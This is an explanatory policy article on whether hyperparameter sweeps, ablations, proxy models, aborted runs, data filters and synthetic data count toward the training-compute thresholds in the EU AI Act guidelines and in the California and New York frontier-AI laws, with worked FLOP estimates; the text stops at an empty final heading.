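# Whether experiments, aborted runs and ablations count toward a model's legal training compute

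## What counts as training compute, and what other work goes into a model?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York use it to pick out the most powerful models for extra oversight. Once a model's total passes a fixed number, its developer takes on duties such as testing the model, publishing information about it or notifying a regulator. What belongs in the total is much less clear, because developers do a lot of computing besides the training that produces the finished model.

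A developer building one large language model might spend several months training three hundred small trial models to settle on a recipe. It might then start a large run, abandon it when it goes wrong 70% of the way through, correct the recipe, and complete a new run from scratch. If it releases only the final model, which of these operations count toward that model's training compute?

The narrowest definition of training compute counts only the final run, and the widest counts all computation since the project began. The totals can differ greatly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models accounted for less than a quarter of three AI companies' spending on research and development compute. That category covers all the computation a developer uses to build models, including work that leads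 to no release.

### Counting the operations in one run

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP here measures an amount of work, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an NVIDIA A100 chip running at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week.

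Chips in real training jobs run well below their peak speed, so a count based on hardware must also include utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. One example is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on NVIDIA's H100. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP.

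The other method starts from the model. A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data the computer performs a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should move to improve the prediction. The forward pass costs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass roughly four. That gives the usual approximation:

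C = 6 x parameters x tokens

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The Commission accepts this formula for large "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, C = 6 x 10^11 x 10^13 = 6 x 10^24 FLOP. Let this be the finished run in the example above.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the large first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers update its weights using a score for each attempt. Here, "final training run" means the whole sequence of runs that produces the finished model's weights, including post-training.

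Post-training once took so little compute that it could be ignored. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% if one small robotics model is excluded, which is partly why they recommended counting only pre-training. That reason is now weaker. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. Epoch expects that this kind of post-training could soon make up most of the total in leading models. The six-operations formula also fits this stage less well, because the model generates many attempts using only forward passes.

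### The work outside the final training run

Before a large run, engineers must choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In a hyperparameter sweep, they train the same model many times with different values and compare the errors at the end. They then discard all of these models and carry only the chosen value over to the large run.

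Sweeps at full size would take far too much compute, so engineers train small proxy models to predict which choices will work for a large one. Often they train a series of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Again, no weights carry over to the finished model. Engineers take only a setting from the proxies, or a forecast of how large the finished model should be and how much data it should train on. A proxy with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, takes 1.2 x 10^20 FLOP. At that size, the three hundred trial models in the example take 3.6 x 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the finished run. But some proxies are much larger, and a single trial with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens takes 6 x 10^22 FLOP, more than all three hundred together.

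An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a model's design or training to measure its effect. Engineers might train two otherwise identical models, one with a new type of layer and one without, and compare them. If the new layer helps, they include it in the design. Otherwise, they learn to leave it out, which may be very useful to the team but adds nothing to the files the finished model uses.

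Data-selection experiments come in two forms that a rule might well treat differently. In one, engineers train proxy models on different mixtures of web pages, code and books, then adopt the best proportions, so the result is again a setting. In the other, a model scores candidate documents and the developer keeps the good ones. The scoring model's weights don't go into the finished model, but its scores determine which text the finished model trains on. Scoring also takes a nontrivial amount of compute. A filter with a billion parameters that processes 10 trillion tokens needs only forward passes, but these still come to 2 x 10^22 FLOP. With synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model, the computation creates the text as well as choosing it. Epoch AI estimates that generating such data for one Microsoft model, phi-4, took about 25% of its pre-training compute, and calls that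 case relatively extreme.

Teams also abandon large runs when the error shoots up and never recovers, when someone finds a bug in the data, or when a better recipe turns up and finishing the old run seems a waste of money. If the engineers start the next run from fresh random weights, as in the example, they keep only the knowledge of what went wrong. If they load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training) and continue with new settings, the finished model includes all the training up to that checkpoint, even if the team records the continuation as a new run. In the example, the abandoned run had the same size as its successor and stopped after 7 trillion tokens, so it used 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP.

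A rollback is the same thing on a smaller scale. The engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training done since. If they notice trouble 200 billion tokens after the last good checkpoint, the discarded training used 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of the run. When a hardware fault caused the trouble, the computer repeats the lost steps. When the training itself went wrong, the team may skip a batch of data or lower the learning rate before resuming, so they have at least learned something from the lost stretch.

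Deleting a checkpoint is different from discarding a branch. Developers save many checkpoints during a run and later delete most of them to free storage, but the operations that produced a deleted checkpoint still shape all the weights that came after it. A discarded branch is a version of a model that engineers trained and then abandoned, with none of its weights passed on. For example, they might continue one checkpoint in three ways, each with a different set of late-stage data, and keep the best. The training up to that checkpoint still contributes to the finished model, but the other two branches are discarded. If they instead average the weights of all three, a common technique, no branch is discarded because each contributes to the finished model.

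### The thresholds

The lowest legal threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model above this threshold is likely to fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose models if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. According to the Commission's guidelines, it can fine providers from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

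California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California requires developers of such models to publish a transparency report when they deploy one, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, according to the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York figure comes from *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

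For most models, the choice of what to count doesn't change which legal thresholds they cross. In the example, the finished run used 6 x 10^24 FLOP, which is sixty times the lowest threshold, and no reasonable addition would bring it to 10^26. The choice does matter for the EU's 10^25 threshold. The finished run reaches 60% of it, and including the abandoned run raises the total to 1.02 x 10^25, just over the line. The three hundred trial models add very little to the total.

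Heim and Koessler doubt that the fine details of measurement matter much, because the compute in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, growing from 6 x 10^24 to 10^25 takes between four and five months, so a developer that stays below the threshold with one model will probably reach it with the next. Their argument is reasonable for small differences, but it is weaker where the wide count is four times the narrow one, a gap equal to a full year of growth. It is also little help to a company that has to decide now whether to notify a regulator.

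### Three tests a rule could use

The simplest rule, which we can call the weights test, would count only operations that shaped the final model's weights. It includes pre-training, post-training and any earlier run whose checkpoint the developer carried forward, and it excludes everything the developer discarded. The EU guidelines use something close to this test for general-purpose models without systemic risk, and California's list of what to include (the original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications) also describes work on the weights. A developer can apply the test using training logs. However, it misses computation that can greatly improve a model without directly changing its weights, most obviously the generation of synthetic data.

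The capability test counts operations that contributed to what the model can do. The EU guidelines use it to decide whether a model carries systemic risk, but exempt computation that helps only through lessons people learn from it. Some such exemption seems hard to avoid, because almost any experiment contributes to a model in some sense, but the boundary is awkward to draw. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2023 text in favour of strict limits on advanced AI, includes every computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed the model. It traces this chain of causes backwards until a human has made a significant change to the input.

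Any rule that exempts what people learn from experiments will have trouble with cases like the hyperparameter sweep. The sweep helps determine the final model's weights, because a different winner would have meant a different learning rate. If an engineer studies the curves and settles on a value somewhere between the best two, that judgment arguably breaks the causal chain from the sweep to the weights. A script that selects the value with the lowest error and launches the large run does not break it. The sweep would then count only when a script made the choice, which is odd because the operations are identical in both cases.

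Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want a much wider count that includes all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. Under this project test, every operation used for the project counts, including the abandoned run and the trial models. Their main reason is that narrow counts invite gaming, and they list the exclusion of discarded branches among the practices that would let developers hide much of their work. But the test has no natural boundary. If the three hundred trial models settle the recipe for both this year's model and next year's, it is unclear whether each model's count should include all of the trial compute or only a share. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas will remain and propose itemised reports to regulators, which would disclose the problem but not resolve it.

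When a developer does all the work itself, work that passes a narrower one of the three tests usually passes the broader ones too. Models built on someone else's weights are the exception. If a developer starts from a model that another company has released openly, the original training passes the weights test because it shaped the surviving weights, but Casper and colleagues would leave it out of the project's total because the developer did not pay for it.

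The table shows how the tests apply to each kind of work. "Depends" means the answer depends on whether lessons and settings count as a contribution.

| Work | What reaches the finished model | Weights test | Capability test | Project test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperparameter sweep | A setting | No | Depends | Yes |
| Proxy model | A setting or a forecast | No | Depends | Yes |
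| Ablation | A design choice, or only knowledge | No | Depends | Yes |
| Trial of data mixtures | A setting | No | Depends | Yes |
| Model that filters data | Data | No | Probably | Yes |
| Aborted run, fresh start | Only knowledge | No | Depends | Yes |
| Aborted run, up to a reused checkpoint | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stretch lost in a rollback | Only knowledge, if anything | No | Depends | Yes |
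| Deleted checkpoint on the path to the final weights | Weights, through later training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded branch, after the split | Only knowledge | No | Depends | Yes |

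## What does the EU guidance include and leave out?

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the systemic-risk category, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, does not define "cumulative".

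According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a model's training compute includes computation used across activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital introduces its examples, pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but they create no duties of their own.

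Read literally, this wording could cover many experiments. A developer runs a hyperparameter sweep to make the next model better, so the sweep is an activity intended to enhance that model's capabilities. The same is true of an ablation, and even of a failed architecture trial, because the wording depends on the developer's intent, not the result.

There are also good arguments for a narrower reading. Article 51(2) counts computation used for "its" training, meaning the training of the model in question, whereas a sweep trains other models. According to the recital, the law counts computation because the total roughly indicates what a model can do. A failed trial adds little or nothing to the model's capabilities. But the count can't be limited to training in the strict sense, because the recital explicitly includes synthetic data generation.

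The Commission took up the problem in July 2025. Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers what providers should count. (A provider, roughly, is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market.)

### Two definitions of training compute

Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it means all the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, or one whose provider is checking whether it belongs in that category, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model. The July text's cross-references to these definitions mistakenly point to paragraphs 115 and 116, which are about enforcement and review.

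A provider may therefore need two compute totals for the same model. It compares the narrower total with 10^23 FLOP, the level the Commission uses to recognise general-purpose models, and the cumulative total with 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9 x 10^22 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data, generated by another model with 10 billion parameters. Generating them took only forward passes, which used about 2 x 10^22 FLOP. These passes didn't update the new model's parameters, so the narrower total stays at 9 x 10^22 FLOP, just below the lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models. The cumulative total is 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP, but the provider doesn't use that figure for the lower threshold.

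The narrower definition also excludes most experiments. Sweeps, ablations and architecture trials update parameters, but only those of trial models that the developer discards. Under the cumulative definition, the provider has to ask whether the work contributed to what the finished model can do. A sweep arguably counts, because finding a better learning rate produces a better model.

Annex A.1 does not settle whether the attempts a model makes at each task during reinforcement learning contribute "directly" to parameter updates. The updates require these attempts, but generating an attempt doesn't itself change a parameter. The doubt matters only near 10^23, since the attempts clearly contribute to the model's capabilities and so belong in the cumulative total.

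### The general rule and its exceptions

In paragraph 119, the European Commission explains that it can't provide a complete list of what counts because the methods are too varied and change too quickly. Its general rule is that providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", particularly any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The rule includes future compute because the Commission expects providers to estimate their total before the large pre-training run begins.

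The recital's test is slightly different. It depends on whether the developer intended the compute to improve the model, while the guidelines' test depends on whether the compute contributed to the model. The two tests usually give the same answer for successful work. They differ when work fails, because a developer can use 10^23 FLOP trying to improve a model and contribute nothing to it.

Paragraph 122 then gives six examples of compute that providers need not include in the cumulative total:

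- **Public synthetic data.** Providers can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
- **Diagnostics.** This covers model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as long as the work is purely diagnostic and does not help to improve the model.
- **Human lessons.** Providers can leave out compute that improves the model only through what people learn from it.
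- **Parent models.** In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one. The training of that larger "parent" need not count.
- **Auxiliary models.** Reward models score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and value functions predict how well an attempt will turn out. Their training need not count either.
- **Recomputed activations.** Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass. Developers often delete them to save memory and compute them again during the backward pass. If they recompute all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so this exclusion can remove a quarter of the work actually done.

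Some of these exclusions follow from the general rule. An evaluation doesn't make the model more capable, and neither does computing the same activations twice. But a parent model obviously contributes to the capabilities of the model that imitates it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97% of its parent's capabilities, and training it took only 3% of the compute that had gone into the parent. By the general rule, the parent's training ought to count. The Commission excludes it anyway, and gives no reason. (It gives one only for public synthetic data.)

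The exclusion covers only the compute used to train the parent. If the parent then generates private training text for the smaller model, that work looks like ordinary synthetic data generation, which providers should count. This is an inference, since Annex A.1 doesn't discuss this case.

A provider can't work out the exclusions from the general rule alone, and must argue by analogy when an experiment isn't on the Commission's list. The list is open-ended, since the Commission calls its entries examples and says the list "may change as technology evolves". A provider may also count everything on its cluster if that is easier, but it then risks crossing a threshold it could have stayed below.

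### Lessons learnt by humans

The most important exclusion for experiments covers compute that enhances capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's two examples are "exploratory research projects that result in more efficient training techniques" and "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded".

The exclusion also covers some successful research. In the research example, the work succeeded and may have made the finished model far better, but the provider can leave out the compute because only knowledge passed from the research to the model. In the synthetic data example, the compute is excluded only if both the experiment fails and the developer discards the results. If the experiment works and the data go into the training set, the compute counts. Discarding data isn't enough by itself, since under paragraph 120 the compute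 used to generate rejected samples still counts when the round of data generation succeeds.

The exclusion covers experiments that helped the finished model only through what people learned from them, so it doesn't cover an experiment whose weights or private training data reach that model. The exclusion has no size limit, so as worded it lets a provider leave out a research project that used 10^24 FLOP as well as one that used 10^20.

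The guidelines don't mention ablations, architecture trials or hyperparameter sweeps in connection with the exclusion, so what follows about each of them is inference.

Ablations are the easiest to classify. Suppose engineers train two 10-billion-parameter models, one with a new layer and one without, on a trillion tokens each. Together the two runs take 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP. The model with the new layer reaches the same error with less computation, so the team adopts the layer and deletes both models. This is very close to the Commission's example of research that leads to a more efficient training technique. The exclusion depends on how the compute helped, and here it helped because the engineers learned something from the runs. One could object that the research was not "exploratory", because the team was testing a part for a model it planned to launch the following month, but that word appears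 only in the Commission's example.

The case for leaving out a failed architecture trial is even stronger. The Commission's example of failure concerns synthetic data, but there seems little reason to treat a failed architecture more strictly. If the engineers learnt something useful from the trial, the human-lessons exclusion covers it, and if they learnt nothing, the trial contributed nothing to the finished model's capabilities, so the general rule doesn't count it. The provider can leave it out either way, unless the team reuses some of the trial's weights or data. The best argument for including it would come from the recital, under which it is enough that the trial was intended to improve the model's capabilities.

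The hyperparameter sweep is the hard case. A provider would say that the sweep taught its engineers which learning rate works, and that this counts as a lesson even though it is a single number. A critic would answer that more efficient training techniques are general knowledge that a team can use for years, whereas the chosen learning rate is an ingredient of one particular model. The provider has the stronger argument when engineers study the results and make the choice, because the Commission asks how the compute contributed and its wording does not require the lesson to be general.

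When a script picks the best configuration from a sweep and launches the large run, the provider has a weaker case for excluding the sweep's compute. The sweep has improved the model without anyone learning from it, at least until someone reads the logs. The provider could reply that people designed the search, chose the range of values and approved the budget, but those decisions relied on what they already knew rather than on the sweep's results. On the plain wording of the guidance, an automatic sweep falls under the general rule and its compute counts.

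The Commission seems unlikely to have wanted this result, since a regulator would struggle to find out months later whether anyone had looked at the curves before the large run started. But as developers leave more of these choices to software, fewer experiments will help *only* through what people learn from them. More and more compute could then count toward the total without the Commission changing the guidance.

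### What changed after the consultation

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had given a much plainer answer three months earlier, in a working document published for comment in April 2025. That document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), limited the cumulative total to work that was part of training the model or fed directly into it. It excluded activities carried out before the large pre-training run, such as research and development, prototyping and testing, smaller test runs, and hyperparameter tuning.

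| Point | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule for the cumulative total | Work that is part of training or feeds directly into it | All compute that contributed or will contribute to capabilities |
| Experiments before the large pre-training run | Outside the total | Outside if they help only through human lessons |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Outside, by name | Not mentioned |
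| Synthetic data from another company | Inside, with reasonable estimates | Outside if publicly accessible |
| Level for recognising a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The final text has a broader rule than the draft and a longer list of exceptions. For example, the draft's section on what to count had no exclusions for parent models or reward models. The Commission also relaxed its precision requirement, accepting estimates within 30%, whereas the draft presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%.

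The Commission may have dropped the draft's words about hyperparameter tuning because it decided that some of this work should count after all, or because it thought the new exclusion already covered it. The second explanation seems more likely, because there were good reasons to abandon the draft's cut-off other than wanting to count tuning. The AI Office was excluding activities carried out before the pre-training run while including synthetic data, which developers often generate before that run. The draft's exclusion also didn't clearly apply to a sweep that sets the learning rate for reinforcement learning, because that sweep takes place after pre-training. A rule based on contribution avoids both problems.

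Still, a provider can no longer cite a line that excludes its sweep by name. The draft is weak evidence for how to read the final text, because the AI Office stated at the top that the draft did not prejudge the Commission's decision.

Part of the old cut-off survives in paragraph 23 of the final guidelines, where a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which may come "after smaller experimental training runs". The lifecycle determines how long duties such as risk assessment last. It can't also determine which compute counts, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts even if the developer generated the data before the run. So the definition doesn't exclude earlier experiments, though a provider might argue that they can't belong to a model that did not yet exist.

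The consultation was open to companies, civil society groups, academics and public authorities from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The European Commission states that it took their responses into account, along with comments from member states and from experts brought together by its Joint Research Centre. It explains one resulting change, the increase in the proposed level from 10^22 to 10^23. Several of the models behind the lower figure came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided they were unrepresentative. Annex A.1 doesn't explain the new wording on experiments or record what respondents asked for on that point, so it is not clear from the guidelines whether the Commission dropped the explicit exclusion of the sweep because someone objected to it.

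### How far a provider can rely on the guidelines

In paragraph 9 of the guidelines, the European Commission says they set out its interpretation of the AI Act, on which it will base its enforcement, though it will still have to assess each case individually. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's view is what matters for most providers, because only the Commission enforces these rules. A company that leaves out its ablations and documents why is following the Commission's published reading. The Court would probably face the question only if a provider challenged a fine or a decision about its model, and it would then start from the Act rather than Annex A.1. It could decide that "intended to enhance" covers failed experiments, or that computation used for a model's own training excludes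 sweeps altogether, whether a person or a program picks the best run. The exclusion of experiments that only yield lessons for people has no counterpart in Article 51 or recital 111, so it is more vulnerable to such a ruling than, say, the inclusion of private synthetic data.

Under Article 51(1), the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category even if its training compute is below 10^25. It can do so if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on criteria such as the number of users, the training data and the model's level of autonomy. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission will consider, among other things, how far the total exceeds the threshold. A model that reaches 1.02 x 10^25 only because of a disputed experiment would be in a better position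 than one at 5 x 10^25, although the provider would still bear the burden of proof.

The compute threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act has not changed. The AI Act Service Desk reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026 and marks the passages changed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Article 51 has no such marks. The Commission could change the threshold only by adopting a delegated act, a binding measure made under powers in the law. It can change what counts towards the threshold much more easily, because it can amend or withdraw its guidelines whenever it thinks experience or technology requires it.

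The July 2025 text was formally a draft whose content the Commission had approved. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), formal adoption was to follow once translations were ready. The Commission's website now offers the guidelines in all 24 official languages. The Commission's question-and-answer page about the guidelines repeats the thresholds and the point about the Court of Justice, but doesn't discuss experiments.

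Enforcement may provide more detailed answers, if they become public, but the Commission doesn't turn to fines first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expected these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers when discussion isn't enough.

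Such discussions depend on what companies are willing to disclose. In March 2026, an AI Office official described the larger providers as hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). They are also the most likely to have experiments big enough to affect the total. If the AI Office does tell one of them how to treat an automatic sweep, it may well do so in private, leaving other developers with only the wording of paragraph 122 to go on.

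## Do data-selection experiments and small trial models count in the EU?

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines has two rules that look inconsistent for synthetic data that is generated but never used for training. Under paragraph 120, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Under paragraph 122, a developer whose synthetic-data experiment fails can leave out the compute, provided it discards the results.

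The Commission counts the 90 rejects because generating all 100 was "necessary to create the selected 10". Nobody can tell which ten are best without generating the others, so the rejects helped produce the data that reached the model. A failed experiment produces no data for the model and only teaches people that the idea doesn't work. Although the Commission doesn't put it in these terms, the principle behind both paragraphs seems to be that compute counts if it helped make something that goes into the finished model, but not if it produced only human knowledge.

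### Where one experiment ends

This principle is harder to apply when a developer tries several options and keeps one. Suppose a team writes ten recipes for synthetic textbooks and uses a 10-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens from each, at 2 x 10^22 FLOP per recipe. It keeps the set that performs best in small tests and deletes the other nine. If each recipe was a separate experiment, the nine rejected ones failed, and only 2 x 10^22 FLOP of generation counts. If the recipes were candidates in a single selection process, all ten count, for a total of 2 x 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the 10^25 threshold.

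The Commission gives no rule for choosing between these descriptions. It probably matters whether the recipes were based on different ideas. If they were, the engineers learnt which ideas fail, which is close to the Commission's own example. If the ten sets came from one recipe run with ten random seeds, the engineers learnt nothing from the nine rejected sets, and this is the 100-samples case on a larger scale. Many real cases will fall between these two, and a provider could afterwards pick the description that gives the lower compute count, with little risk that a regulator could prove it wrong.

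Rejected samples are also hard to count. A developer might generate 10 answers or 100 to get the same training example, and the compute would differ tenfold. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position. They would count the compute used to generate synthetic data only when the data depend on the current state of the model in training, and would leave it out when a developer could reuse the data for another model.

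Their example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

The Commission did not distinguish between reusable and model-specific data, and recital 111 names synthetic data generation without qualification, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. So a provider has to estimate how many samples were rejected even for private synthetic data that it bought. In the April 2025 draft, the Commission accepted that buyers may not know the rejection rate and allowed reasonable estimates if buyers documented their method. The final text has only the general 30% error margin, which is little help when the seller might have thrown away half of the samples or 99% of them.

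Paragraph 120 applies only to synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. As worded, a developer that publishes the 10 selected samples can leave out the compute for both those samples and the 90 rejects. Casper and colleagues would also exempt open resources, but suggest regulators still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before it started work on the model. Otherwise a developer could publish its own half-finished components to keep them out of the count. The Commission's guidelines contain no such safeguard for synthetic data.

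### When a person chooses the data

Many data-selection experiments help a developer choose among existing texts and generate no new text for the finished model. Whether their compute counts depends largely on who or what makes the choice.

For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model released in July 2025, Hugging Face trained trial models of the same size on 50 to 100 billion tokens each to compare data mixtures. Each trial took between 9 x 10^20 and 1.8 x 10^21 FLOP. The engineers compared the trial models' scores and started the real run with about 85% web text, 12% code and 3% mathematics. No weights or data passed from the trials to the finished model.

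The exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" fits this case well. The case resembles the hyperparameter sweep whose results engineers study before choosing a setting, and a better data mixture also lets a model reach the same ability with less training. The provider doesn't need the auxiliary-model exclusion, which fits trial models badly, as the next case illustrates.

### When a program chooses the mixture

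RegMix, a method that Qian Liu and colleagues published in 2024, automates the choice of data mixture. It draws 512 random mixtures of the available sources and trains a separate tiny model, of one million parameters, on a billion tokens of each. It then fits a regression that predicts a model's error from its mixture, applies the regression to many untried mixtures, and returns the one with the lowest predicted error. The developer trains the large model on that mixture. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar procedure, under constraints that its researchers set, for Olmo 3, a family of open models released in November 2025.

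If the results of the trial runs set the training proportions without human intervention, the general rule seems to apply, as with the automatic hyperparameter sweep, and the compute counts. Paragraph 120 strengthens this conclusion, because the developer needed all 512 trials to find one mixture, much as a developer needs all 100 samples to find the best 10. A provider could object that the 10 samples themselves go into the model, whereas the trials supply only a set of percentages. That difference is real, but the general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the percentages did contribute.

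People can also learn from an automated procedure. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that web text was more closely associated with good results on later tests than sources with a better reputation, such as Wikipedia. This lesson doesn't bring the compute within the exclusion, because the exclusion requires that the compute helped *only* through lessons learnt by people, and here it also helped through the data mixture.

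An engineer can approve the proposed mixture, which is a list of percentages, without learning from the experiments that produced it. Dozens of researchers worked on Olmo 3, and probably every developer has someone look at a mixture before spending millions of dollars on it. The provider has a stronger case if the engineer studies the regression, disagrees with part of it and changes the numbers.

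A provider might instead rely on the exclusion for compute used to train "auxiliary model(s) such as value functions or reward models". The list is open-ended, and Erben and colleagues define auxiliary models broadly, as specialised models that guide the training of other models. A proxy that determines the data mixture could meet that description. If so, nearly all of its compute would be excluded, because developers do little with a proxy besides train it.

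The exclusion for auxiliary models probably doesn't cover proxy models, though its wording leaves room for a provider to argue that it does. Reward models and value functions supply signals while the main model trains, whereas a proxy is a small stand-in for the main model and is used before the large run starts. Also, if every trial model were auxiliary, a provider could leave out the training of trial models whether or not a human learnt anything, and the Commission's condition about human lessons would have very little effect.

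### When a filter chooses the documents

SmolLM3's training data included FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages that Hugging Face built in 2024. To build it, the company had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to reproduce those grades, ran the classifier over an existing web collection of 15 trillion tokens, and kept the pages with a grade of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

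No person could read 15 trillion tokens, and the classifier's scores determined which pages were kept. The human-lessons exclusion therefore can't cover running the classifier, although it may cover earlier experiments in which engineers compared the results of different cut-offs.

The auxiliary-model exclusion is more promising for a filter than for a proxy. Like a reward model, a filter scores text, and its scores shape what the main model learns. But the Commission excludes only the compute used to *train* auxiliary models and doesn't mention the compute used to run them. For a filter this matters a lot. Training a filter with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 x 10^19 FLOP. Running it over 15 trillion tokens takes only forward passes, but far more of them:

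2 x 10^9 x 1.5 x 10^13 = 3 x 10^22 FLOP

So the run takes 500 times as much compute as the training, and the exclusion, even if it applies, removes only the small part.

Whether the run counts is debatable. The case for counting it is that the filter clearly contributes to the model's capabilities, which is why developers use it, and that its results reach the training data without a person interpreting them first. The developer must also score the bad pages to find the good ones, so the reasoning about the 100 samples applies here too. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face ran the classifier on more than eleven tokens for each one it kept.

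The more natural reading is that running a private filter counts, because the Commission's general rule is broad and its list of exclusions has no entry for preprocessing. One argument against counting it is that recital 111 and paragraph 120 both refer to *generating* data, whereas a filter only scores web pages that already exist. In the 100-samples example, the Commission also counts the compute that produced the samples and doesn't mention the compute that picked the best 10. Erben and colleagues' rule is narrower than the Commission's. They would generally leave out data preprocessing but count active learning, in which a developer chooses data according to how the model in training currently performs. They would therefore count a filter only if it tracks the model's progress.

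Whether a developer that downloads FineWeb-Edu must count the compute someone else used to filter it is a separate question. The exclusion for public data covers only the generation of synthetic data, and FineWeb-Edu consists of real web pages. But the Commission's reason for the exclusion, that it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data, applies at least as well to filtered data. It would also be strange to count the compute used to filter public web pages but exempt the compute used to generate public synthetic text.

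The same difference between generating and grading appears in post-training. For Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, Erben and colleagues describe a pipeline in which several models answer a set of prompts and another capable model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers. The developer then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, leaving some answers unused. If a company kept data like this private, paragraph 120 would cover the unused answers, but only the general rule could cover the grading.

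Some filters aim to make a model safer rather than more capable. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data, so that counting compute never discourages it. The Commission has no such exclusion, but its general rule already leaves out a filter that adds nothing to the model's capabilities. The two kinds of filter are hard to tell apart, since one that removes spam and abuse may make a model both safer and more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against any exemption for safety techniques because such techniques often improve capabilities too.

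### How large these items are

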